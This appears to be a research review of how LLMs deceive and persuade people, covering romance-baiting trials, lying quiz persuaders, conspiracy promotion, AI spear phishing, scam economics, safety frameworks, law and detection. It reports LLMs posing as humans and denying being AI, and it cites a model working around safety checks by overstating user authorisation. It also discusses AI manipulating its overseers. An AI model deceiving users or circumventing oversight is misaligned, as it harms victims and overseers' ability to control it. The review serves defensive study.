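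The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training. The LLM partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. It kept summaries of earlier days, texted in a casual style and denied being an AI.

At the end of the week, the participants rated both partners on several trust scales. The LLM scored significantly higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), which includes whether people felt they could confide in their partner. It also scored significantly higher on connection (p = 0.020) and on the overall average (p = 0.007). Its higher scores on reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online conversation (p = 0.085) were not significant. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. When the LLM asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked.

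### Reanalysing the seven-day result

Those percentages are 10 and 4 people out of 22. Everyone met both partners, so the appropriate test uses only the people who did what one partner asked but not the other. The paper reports only the total for each partner, not how many people did what both asked, so that number can't be calculated.

The difference in compliance is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. In that case, six people complied only with the LLM and nobody complied only with the human. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 0.03. If three, two or one of the four installed both apps, the probability is 0.07, 0.11 or 0.15, respectively. If none did, the split is ten to four and the probability is 0.18. The evidence on trust is stronger, although only emotional trust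 would pass a standard correction for testing four scales.

The two requests also differed. The LLM recommended a productivity app that its character had supposedly helped improve, while the human recommended a puzzle app. Someone might install the first as a favour to a friend and ignore the second because they don't like puzzles. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so some participants may have thought installing the app was part of the study.

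The human partners did the texting as part of their regular work. They lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and didn't face the threats that trafficked workers do, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM. They may have written to it more because they liked it, or they may have come to like it because it was more available and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Limiting an AI's responses to human length and speed eliminated its lead over coached debaters, and a similar limit might have narrowed the gap here.

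We can't tell from this experiment how much feedback contributed, because both persuaders could adapt and no participant texted an LLM that ignored their replies. Parts of the week were fixed in advance. For example, the LLM's character fell ill on the fourth day in every conversation. Participants praised the LLM for listening well, but some of that praise might have been for a warm style that was the same for everyone.

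The trial shows that an LLM can pass as a person through a week of friendly texting. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all decided their partner was human. When they learned that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, far more than expected by chance. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but participants could still tell the partners apart once they had a reason to try.

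### Truth and lies in a paid quiz

The LLM in that experiment lied to everyone about being human, so there was no honest version to compare it with. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared honest and deceptive persuasion directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others discussed each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

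| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised the share of correct answers by 12.2 points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 points when it lied. People who took the quiz alone got only about 30% of answers wrong, so honest persuasion had fewer answers to change than lying did. Claude corrected 41% of those errors when it was honest and spoiled 22% of the answers that would have been right when it lied, so by this measure honesty was about twice as persuasive. Because the two measures point in opposite directions, the experiment doesn't settle whether honesty has an advantage, but it clearly shows that an LLM can mislead people who are paid for correct answers.

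A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found much the same. Honest arguments raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and deceptive ones lowered it to 57.8%.

The models' lies also became less effective as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the last. When it argued for right answers, the share did not decline significantly. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern, but human persuaders' influence held steady whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

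People seem to have lost trust in the LLM after catching it in a lie. If someone remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who spot a lie may know more and need less advice, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference. Liu and colleagues found that the LLMs used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely", and they cite earlier research in which confident speakers lost credibility once their claims proved false.

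A real liar might keep his influence longer than these LLMs did. They had to lie on about half the questions, chosen at random, whereas the deceptive adviser in the trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues could choose when to lie. A romance scammer can spend months saying things that are true or impossible to check before he tells the lie that matters.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested lies about subjects people may care about more than a quiz. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

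The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, in the direction the LLM was arguing for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
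| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, with or without its safeguards. The newer models had larger effects in both directions. These effects are differences between people's beliefs before and after the conversation, with no control group. However, Costello and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which conversations about unrelated topics changed such beliefs very little.

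Arguing for the truth produced large changes in belief more often, an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the LLM argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its debunking. One reason is that in about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. By this estimate, the freedom to lie accounted for about a third of the standard model's effect, although the instruction may also have made the model more cautious in other ways.

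The rest of the effect did not require many false statements. An LLM can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call "paltering". A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to correct. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points.

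Among the newer models, Claude had the largest effect when promoting theories, even though the fact-checking model rated a smaller share of its claims false (41%) than of Grok's (82%) or Gemini's (89%). Three models are too few to show a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. The other three newer models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2's behavior shows that a highly capable model need not deceive people whenever its user asks, but this offers little protection if a fraudster can choose a different model.

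False beliefs were easy to reverse in this setting. In the first experiment, an LLM corrected its false claims immediately afterwards, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Fraud victims rarely get a correction that quick and specific.

People were also reluctant to act on what they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would publish it. Debunking reduced the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Perhaps people worry about their reputation when they post doubtful claims. If so, this caution may not protect someone who is secretly sending money to an online partner.

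All of these LLMs could respond to what people wrote, so the experiments show what lying adds when a persuader can adapt. They don't show whether adapting helps a liar more than it helps an honest persuader.

### Does more persuasion require more falsehood?

Costello and colleagues allowed the models they tested to lie, except in the experiment that required accuracy. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods designed to make LLMs more persuasive also made false claims more common. Automated fact-checks rated 81% of claims accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

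The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, strategies and training methods. Such an AI would move attitudes by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% across all conditions. It would also make about 22 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Multiplying these averages gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

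The false claims may not be why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to supply information, but the difference was not significant. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Better evidence is that conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of pushing an LLM to produce many facts, because it may run out of reliable ones and invent the rest.

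Lying seems to have helped more in the conspiracy experiments, perhaps because of the difference in subject. Most political questions have plenty of facts on both sides, so false claims add little, but few facts support most conspiracy theories. Investment fraud is more like a conspiracy theory in this respect. A scammer can say many true things about cryptocurrency, but he has to lie about who he is and whether the victim will get her money back.

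### Deception tailored in advance

Spear phishing is sending someone a fraudulent message tailored to them, usually to make them click a link. The sender does all the tailoring before making contact, so the message is open-loop. Spear phishing therefore shows how far a liar can get without reading any replies.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities, in four groups of about 25, and reported the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the group sent emails written by human experts. An LLM that looked people up online and wrote to each of them individually also got 54%, or 56% when a human edited its emails. The older GPT-4 had done worse in an earlier trial, *Devising and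 Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), where 30% to 44% of people clicked in its emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that humans had designed.

The tie at 54% gives little support to individual tailoring. The experts sent all their recipients the same email, which offered research positions to students from any field. One well-chosen email therefore did as well as 25 individual ones, although with such small groups the true difference could be more than 25 points in either direction. The large lead over the ordinary phishing email does not measure the effect of tailoring either, because the experts achieved it with a single email.

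A phishing email's topic can matter more than who writes it. In part of the trial in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 17.6% of people clicked when an LLM wrote about something timely, and 9.8% clicked when a human did. Fewer than 1% clicked when the email used a common phishing theme, whether an LLM or a human wrote it.

A newer and much larger trial provides better evidence that tailoring helps. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that LLMs had personalized using web searches, and 24.2% for emails that humans had personalized. Generic emails written by LLMs had no clear advantage over generic emails written by humans, so the LLMs' success seems to have come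 from the personal details rather than better prose.

A gain of 6 points is far larger than the half-point that personal information added in political conversations. A likely explanation is that a stranger who mentions the recipient's current project seems to have a real reason for writing, whereas knowing someone's job doesn't make an argument about taxes more convincing. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of the survey responses in the two LLM groups gave personalization as a reason for trusting the email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that, across 35 LLM-written emails, readers were less suspicious of the more personalized ones (a correlation of −0.49).

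This could also apply to romance-baiting. The details a scammer remembers may be more useful for making his false identity believable than for choosing an argument.

More information about a target doesn't necessarily help, though. Czybik and colleagues found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of publicly available information about them. This doesn't show that extra detail backfires, because people with more public information may be senior staff who are used to unsolicited emails.

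LLMs might do better today than they did in this trial. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, points out that the trial used only simple models that could run locally, and that participants knew about the study and had already received security training. The humans' lead may matter little to criminals, since each LLM-personalized email cost about three cents.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested LLM-written emails on 108 older volunteers. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on at least one. This shows that some older people are vulnerable, but the study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that LLMs made the emails more dangerous.

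Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than handing over money. Of the 40 people who clicked on the timely LLM-written email in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, only 15 then entered any data. A fixed email can't reassure the other 25, so feedback might help a fraudster most after the click.

### Testing whether feedback helps a liar

Whether LLMs rely on deception to persuade is perhaps the most important question about how they do it, according to Jones and Bergen's review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). To learn whether deception also makes feedback more valuable, researchers would need at least four groups, with an honest or a deceptive persuader who either adapts or follows the best fixed plan. The quantity of interest is:

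Extra gain from feedback when lying = [E(adaptive liar) − E(fixed liar)] − [E(adaptive honest persuader) − E(fixed honest persuader)]

A positive result would mean that feedback helps liars more than it helps honest persuaders, perhaps because liars can notice suspicion and respond to it. A negative result would mean that feedback helps liars less, perhaps because improvised lies can contradict each other.

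The experiment would have to be large because each of the four averages adds random error. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an extra gain of 3 points would take about 2,200 people per group, or 8,700 in total. Detecting an extra gain of 1 point would take about 78,000 people in total.

Both liars would need to tell the same central lie and send about the same amount of text. The targets would need a realistic chance to check what they heard, because noticing a target's suspicion only helps a liar if the target can act on it. The targets would also need something to lose, since people have little reason to be careful about installing a free app.

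A yoked control would be hard to run over several days, because messages written for someone else would soon make no sense. It might be better to randomize only the choice of tactic. When the adaptive liar was about to change tactics, a computcould sometimes substitute a tactic the liar had chosen for another participant, and the liar would then use it to write a coherent reply.

Research ethics allows some deception. An ethics board let Gressel and colleagues hide the LLM's identity because the risks were no greater than those of ordinary online messaging, the study wouldn't have worked without the deception, and participants learned the truth right afterwards. Heiding and colleagues told people to expect marketing emails, without mentioning phishing, and explained the deception later.

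But the features that would make the experiment realistic could also hurt people. Gressel and colleagues kept their trial to seven days partly to limit emotional attachment, and used the app because they could not ethically simulate financial theft. Even so, one participant described the conversations as "almost addictive", and another could hardly believe that a new friend wasn't real. A faithful test would let lonely people become attached for months and then try to take their savings. Repaying the money afterwards would not undo the betrayal, and warning people beforehand would make them more suspicious than real victims are.

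Researchers could ethically run a smaller version using the quiz. Participants would consent beforehand to having a partner who might lie, and they would bet money supplied by the researchers. Some would talk to an LLM that argued for the wrong answer, while others would read the strongest fixed case for it, with the same length and false claims. Two more groups would get honest versions of the conversation and the text. The study would measure whether a lie is more convincing when the LLM can read the person's replies, though it wouldn't reproduce months of misplaced trust.

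## Which threats the evidence supports

Nobody has yet directly measured how much feedback helps a deceptive AI. We can still compare the main threats by asking who sets the goal, what the persuader learns from its targets and how soon, and what stops it from learning more.

The table grades the evidence for five of these threats. A threat is "observed" if someone has documented it outside research, and "shown in experiments" if researchers have produced it under controlled conditions. It is "inferred" if it follows from other evidence but nobody has documented it. The grades don't reflect how much harm each threat could do.

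| Threat | Who sets the goal | Feedback and its timing | What limits the loop | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam gangs using LLMs as assistants | Criminals | Replies within minutes, payments after weeks or months | Staff time, suspicious targets, account bans | Observed |
| Largely automated scams | Criminals | The same | Access to messaging platforms, victims' resistance near the end | Inferred, with experimental support for some stages |
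| Political or commercial persuasion | Campaigns and sellers | Replies at once, sales within days, votes almost never | People's attention, rival messages | Shown in experiments |
| Assistants and companions tuned for approval or engagement | Developers, through the reward they choose | Ratings and further use within minutes or days, harm much later | Users who leave, checks before release | Flattery observed, targeting of vulnerable users shown only in simulations |
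| An AI system pursuing its own aim with its overseers | The system itself | Approval or refusal, usually soon | Few overseers, who can keep records and shut it down | Inferred |

Evidence from insiders and banned accounts confirms that scam gangs use LLMs as assistants. It shows that the gangs find LLMs useful, but not how much more money they make with them. Developers can interrupt this use, as OpenAI did when it banned the group in Cambodia and passed information about it to other companies. But a gang can run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no developer can see the conversations.

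A largely automated scam would go only a little beyond what has been documented. An LLM has won people's trust over a week of texting, and the FBI warns that scammers use AI to generate conversations in bulk. Nobody has documented an LLM that overcomes a victim's resistance and extracts large payments without human help. But a gang could leave that stage to a person and automate everything before it, so it is fairly safe to infer that a scam could be largely automated.

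The experiments on political persuasion are large and show clear effects on attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, but those reports don't establish that the conversations change votes. If rival campaigns had equally persuasive AI, their effects might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

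An assistant tuned for approval can learn to manipulate users even if nobody intends it to. Developers have a commercial reason to train on user ratings, since the ratings are free to collect and satisfied users come back. But a user may rate a reply highly long before its bad effects appear, a problem Williams and colleagues call myopia. The GPT-4o update is a real example of a model becoming too eager to please, but only simulations have shown a model learning to single out vulnerable users.

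The evidence is weakest for an AI system that manipulates its overseers to further its own aim. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six companies to look for cases where a model pursued its own motives. Tests that look for misbehaviour can show that it is possible, but not how common it is.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of real use caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The workarounds served to complete the user's task, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks in tests, so the lack of detected deception is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

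An AI system trying to manipulate its overseers would need to influence only a few people, so average effects across thousands of strangers are weak evidence about this threat. An overseer who reviews hundreds of requests could give the system plenty of feedback, but the system could use that feedback later only if it had memory or was trained on the approvals.

### More targets or better persuasion

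Scammers can make more money by persuading people more effectively or by contacting more of them. Suppose a gang contacts 100,000 people and 2% reply. Of those who reply, 10% keep talking for weeks, and 10% of that group pay, so the gang ends up with 20 victims. These rates are invented, and the table shows what happens if the gang improves them or contacts more people.

| Change | People who reply | People who continue | People who pay |
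| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 40% more of those who continue pay | 2,000 | 200 | 28 |
| 40% better at all three stages | 2,800 | 392 | 55 |
| Ten times as many contacts | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Ten times as many contacts and 40% better at all three stages | 28,000 | 3,920 | 549 |

In the second row, the gang talks to the same number of people as before, but 28 of them pay instead of 20.

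If the success rate at each of k stages rises by a proportion g, the number of victims rises by a factor of (1 + g)<sup>k</sup>. Gains of 40% at three stages multiply it by 2.74, while contacting ten times as many people multiplies it by ten. The gang would need 40% gains at seven stages for better persuasion to produce more victims than the extra contacts would.

A 40% gain is also a high estimate for feedback alone. In the 2025 political study, conversation was roughly 40% more persuasive than a fixed message, but much of that advantage probably came from extra content. Personalization added about 5% in that study. A 5% gain at all three stages would raise the number of victims from 20 to 23.

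However, a small shift in attitudes can have a large relative effect on a rare decision, so percentages of attitude change don't translate directly into payment rates. Suppose willingness to reply follows a bell curve and only the top 2% of people reply. If a better message raises everyone's willingness by 0.12 standard deviations (3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25), about 2.7% reply, a relative gain of 33%. This assumes that the message moves everyone equally, which may be wrong.

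### When cheap labour matters more

Human scammers can't simply contact ten times as many people, because someone has to answer the replies. Suppose each person who replies takes half an hour, and each person who continues takes another 40 hours. Getting the original 20 victims then takes 9,000 hours. If the gang becomes 40% better at all three stages, it gets 55 victims but needs about 17,000 hours, because more people reply and continue.

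With only 9,000 hours available, the better gang would have to contact fewer people and would get 29 victims. If it were better only at the last stage, payment, it would get 28. A gang that is short of staff therefore gains most from skill at that stage, which fits with the gangs giving it to senior workers.

An LLM that did the same work at negligible cost would remove the limit on hours. The gang could then contact a million people and get 200 victims without becoming more persuasive. The additional people might be less susceptible, but contacting them would still produce more victims than a 40% gain at every stage, unless they were less than about a fifth as likely as the original targets to become victims.

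Better adaptation matters more when the gang can't find new targets. If only 100,000 people speak the right language and have enough savings, improving all three stages raises the number of victims from 20 to 55, while cheap labour alone adds no victims once the gang has contacted everyone in that group. An AI system trying to influence three overseers is an extreme case, because it has almost no one else to approach.

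Long scams also give small gains more chances to compound. A victim may have to reply, switch apps, keep talking, make a first investment, add to it several times and then pay a fee. But the gains multiply only if the extra people who pass one stage are as likely as everyone else to pass the next. Suppose a better opening message brings in 800 extra replies from more doubtful people, who are half as likely as usual to continue and, if they do, half as likely to pay. The message would add 2 victims instead of the 8 expected at the usual rates.

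A gang could use an LLM both to save on labour and to adapt to each person, and the two advantages multiply, as the last row of the table shows. The evidence for the labour saving is stronger, so a forecast of more automated fraud doesn't depend on LLMs being unusually good at reading people.

### Why real effects may be smaller

All this assumes that people pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. They also acknowledge that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. If a conversation moves attitudes by 13 points but only 5% of the people contacted would take part without payment, the average effect across everyone contacted is 0.65 points.

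This is a serious objection to forecasts of mass political persuasion by chatbots that contact strangers. It applies less to assistants and companions, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots each week. It also applies less to fraud, because a scammer can make a living from the few people who keep responding, even if his average effect across everyone he contacts is small.

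Those few may differ from the people in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept its lead over humans in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, which suggests that the lead doesn't depend on one unusual kind of participant. But everyone in the study had agreed to take part, so these checks don't cover people who would have ignored the invitation.

Effects also fade, and most of the attitude change had gone when researchers contacted participants again months later. This matters much more for a campaign that talks to voters months before an election than for one that talks to them the day before. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the transfer goes through. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, and an assistant that someone uses every day has many opportunities to do so.

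Targets can learn, too. People trusted deceptive LLMs less after catching them in a lie, and warnings about a common scam may protect people who have never met it. But learning depends on noticing the deception. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

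A scammer can move on to targets who haven't learned the same lesson and change his script when a warning spreads, but he still needs a way to reach his targets. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves, and the funnel suggests this could be very effective. Checks that blocked 90% of contacts would cancel a tenfold increase in reach, however persuasive the scammer's model was.

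### How developers treat manipulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they look for and how they respond to them. Google's explicitly covers manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for it in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the current wording. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

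If a model reaches the threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy (whether a model's attempts at manipulation work) and propensity (how often it makes them). The distinction is useful because a model that rarely tries to manipulate anyone might still be very good at it when a fraudster asks.

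OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

OpenAI explained, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI is thinking of mundane, reversible harms, and that the threat will not stay mundane or reversible as models improve. The experiments so far mostly concern mundane harms, but even a mundane harm such as losing one's savings is hard for the victim to reverse.

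Manipulation has since reappeared in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The same four risks appear in a template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

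OpenAI defines capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

Anthropic also treats manipulation differently in its voluntary policy and its legal compliance framework. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not manipulation. Its Frontier Compliance Framework does cover manipulation, although Anthropic didn't list it among the risks when it announced the framework in December 2025.

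In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The model scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test no longer seemed able to distinguish between strong models and partly because the targets were simulated. This caution is reasonable, since simulated targets are poor substitutes for people, but a score in that range is also a good reason to run a harder test with human participants.

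### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

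A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a developer couldn't necessarily avoid them by arguing that it had only rewarded the system for winning approval.

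An LLM that posed as a lover to steal someone's savings would almost certainly fall under the first ban. The ban probably adds little protection, since fraud is already illegal and the gangs behind it operate largely beyond the reach of European regulators. The law could matter more for companion apps, whose makers are easier for regulators to reach. It doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, though, so a regulator might have to rely on the first ban and show that an emotional appeal did significant harm.

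Ordinary political and commercial persuasion would often fall outside both bans. The Act's introductory text exempts common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with the law. An honest chatbot that moves opinions by a few points would probably not count as manipulative, and its effect on any one person would be hard to prove.

### Small effects at a large scale

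Thresholds designed for catastrophes can miss a modest effect repeated many times. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "from a single incident". In 2025, people reported $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI. If LLMs increased those losses by 14%, the increase would be about $1 billion a year, but each victim's loss would be far below the threshold. OpenAI's wording doesn't exclude other severe harms, so the company could count the total, but the definition doesn't require it to.

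Google's threshold could cover many small harms that add up, because it refers to the expected scale of harm rather than to a single incident. But it also requires the model to "substantially" change beliefs and behaviour. A model that saved scammers labour without making their scams more persuasive might not meet this requirement, even if it greatly increased the number of victims. Google has added lower thresholds in some areas for significant but less severe risks. It could do the same for manipulation, but hasn't yet.

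The AI Act is more flexible in one respect, because its introductory text recognises that harm can accumulate over time. That could help with an AI companion that makes someone a little more dependent every week. It is less clear how a regulator would treat a system that harms millions of people when the harm to each is far from significant.

Testing before release isn't enough to find rare harms. Suppose an assistant with 500 million users persuades one in 10,000 to make a seriously harmful decision. That affects 50,000 people, yet a trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. OpenAI is right that some harms are easier to find after release. But monitoring needs a threshold for action, such as a limit on the estimated number of people harmed, and OpenAI's framework sets none for manipulation.

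## Signals that could reveal feedback-driven manipulation

Monitoring can rarely detect manipulation from a single message, because a scammer and a friend can both ask how someone's day went. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three safety filters that companies offer to developers could recognise romance-baiting. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations in which a scammer makes contact and builds trust, along with 250 tax scams, 250 online-shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

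Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the shopping scams, but only 2.0% of the romance-baiting conversations. Gressel and colleagues judged all five romance-baiting flags to be mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of these conversations, also by mistake, for example because it misclassified affectionate teasing as harassment. None of the filters correctly identified any romance-baiting conversation.

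OpenAI's tool and the third filter, Google's Perspective, mainly detect abusive language and missed every tax scam too, so their failure is unsurprising. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it can detect scams involving threats or overpayments. But the conversations were synthetic and stopped before the scammer tried to extract money, so they may have contained nothing for a filter to detect. A filter that flagged them might also flag many real friendships.

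Real scam texts show a similar pattern. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested four LLMs on single messages that people had posted on Reddit. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless messages. All four had the most trouble with "wrong number" texts, which often contain little more than a name and a greeting.

Asking the stranger directly whether they are an AI doesn't help much either. Gressel and colleagues told three older LLMs to pose as a person, then asked them questions such as "Are you an AI?" 300 times. None of the replies disclosed that they came from an AI.

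### Decoy victims

Researchers have few complete scam conversations to study. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, collected new ones with Chatterbox, a system of automated decoys. They invented 37 people with jobs, families, hobbies and AI-generated selfies, and opened accounts for them on Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts liked and reposted popular content but never wrote to anyone first. When a stranger's message looked like a scam, a human reviewer approved a greeting and an LLM then kept the conversation going, on WhatsApp if necessary. Reviewers checked the early replies and approved every selfie and change of platform.

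Over seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the decoys, and Chatterbox talked to 568 of them. Excluding the shortest conversations, the average was 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest conversation had 487 messages over 46 days.

In 95.7% of conversations, the scammer tried to seem likeable or similar to the decoy, whereas only 6.7% involved urgency or scarcity. In 63.4%, the scammer asked to move to another app. These requests came early, although Spokoyny and colleagues give the median as 11 messages in one part of their paper and 24 in another. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in only 2.9% of conversations, after a median of 74 messages.

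Later work by members of the same team found similar timing, though this is not fully independent confirmation. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* describes an August 2026 presentation by Ariana Mirian on more than 1,000 decoy conversations. About two-thirds of the scammers asked to switch platforms, after roughly 25 exchanges, and requests for money came after about 60. Mirian, Vogler and Spokoyny also have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded a company that fights such scams, according to Y Combinator's *BeeSafe AI*.

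Mirian said that scammers were still mostly human and made surprisingly little use of AI, but all the insiders Gressel and colleagues asked said they used ChatGPT. Both accounts could be right, because decoys and victims see only the finished message. One scammer did send Chatterbox a request to improve a sentence, apparently meant for an LLM.

None of these signals is unique to scams. People who meet on dating apps also flatter each other and swap phone numbers, and Chatterbox had no honest conversations for comparison. If, hypothetically, 30% of ordinary online acquaintances asked to switch apps, such a request would only about double the odds of a scam. The whole sequence is more suspicious than any one signal, especially when someone the user has never met becomes affectionate within days, moves the chat elsewhere and later brings up an investment.

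Researchers could also use decoys to measure how much scammers adapt in real scams, without putting any victim at risk. Spokoyny and colleagues point out that Chatterbox can deliberately introduce obstacles or opportunities. Researchers could randomly assign some decoys to express doubts about cryptocurrency and others to express enthusiasm, then compare the scammers' later messages. If the messages hardly differed, the scammers would be following a script.

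### Detection across whole conversations

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that tracks a conversation as it develops. After the first three messages, an LLM summarises the conversation, including who the stranger claims to be and who he appears to be. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat seems high. Another LLM uses the summary to judge whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.

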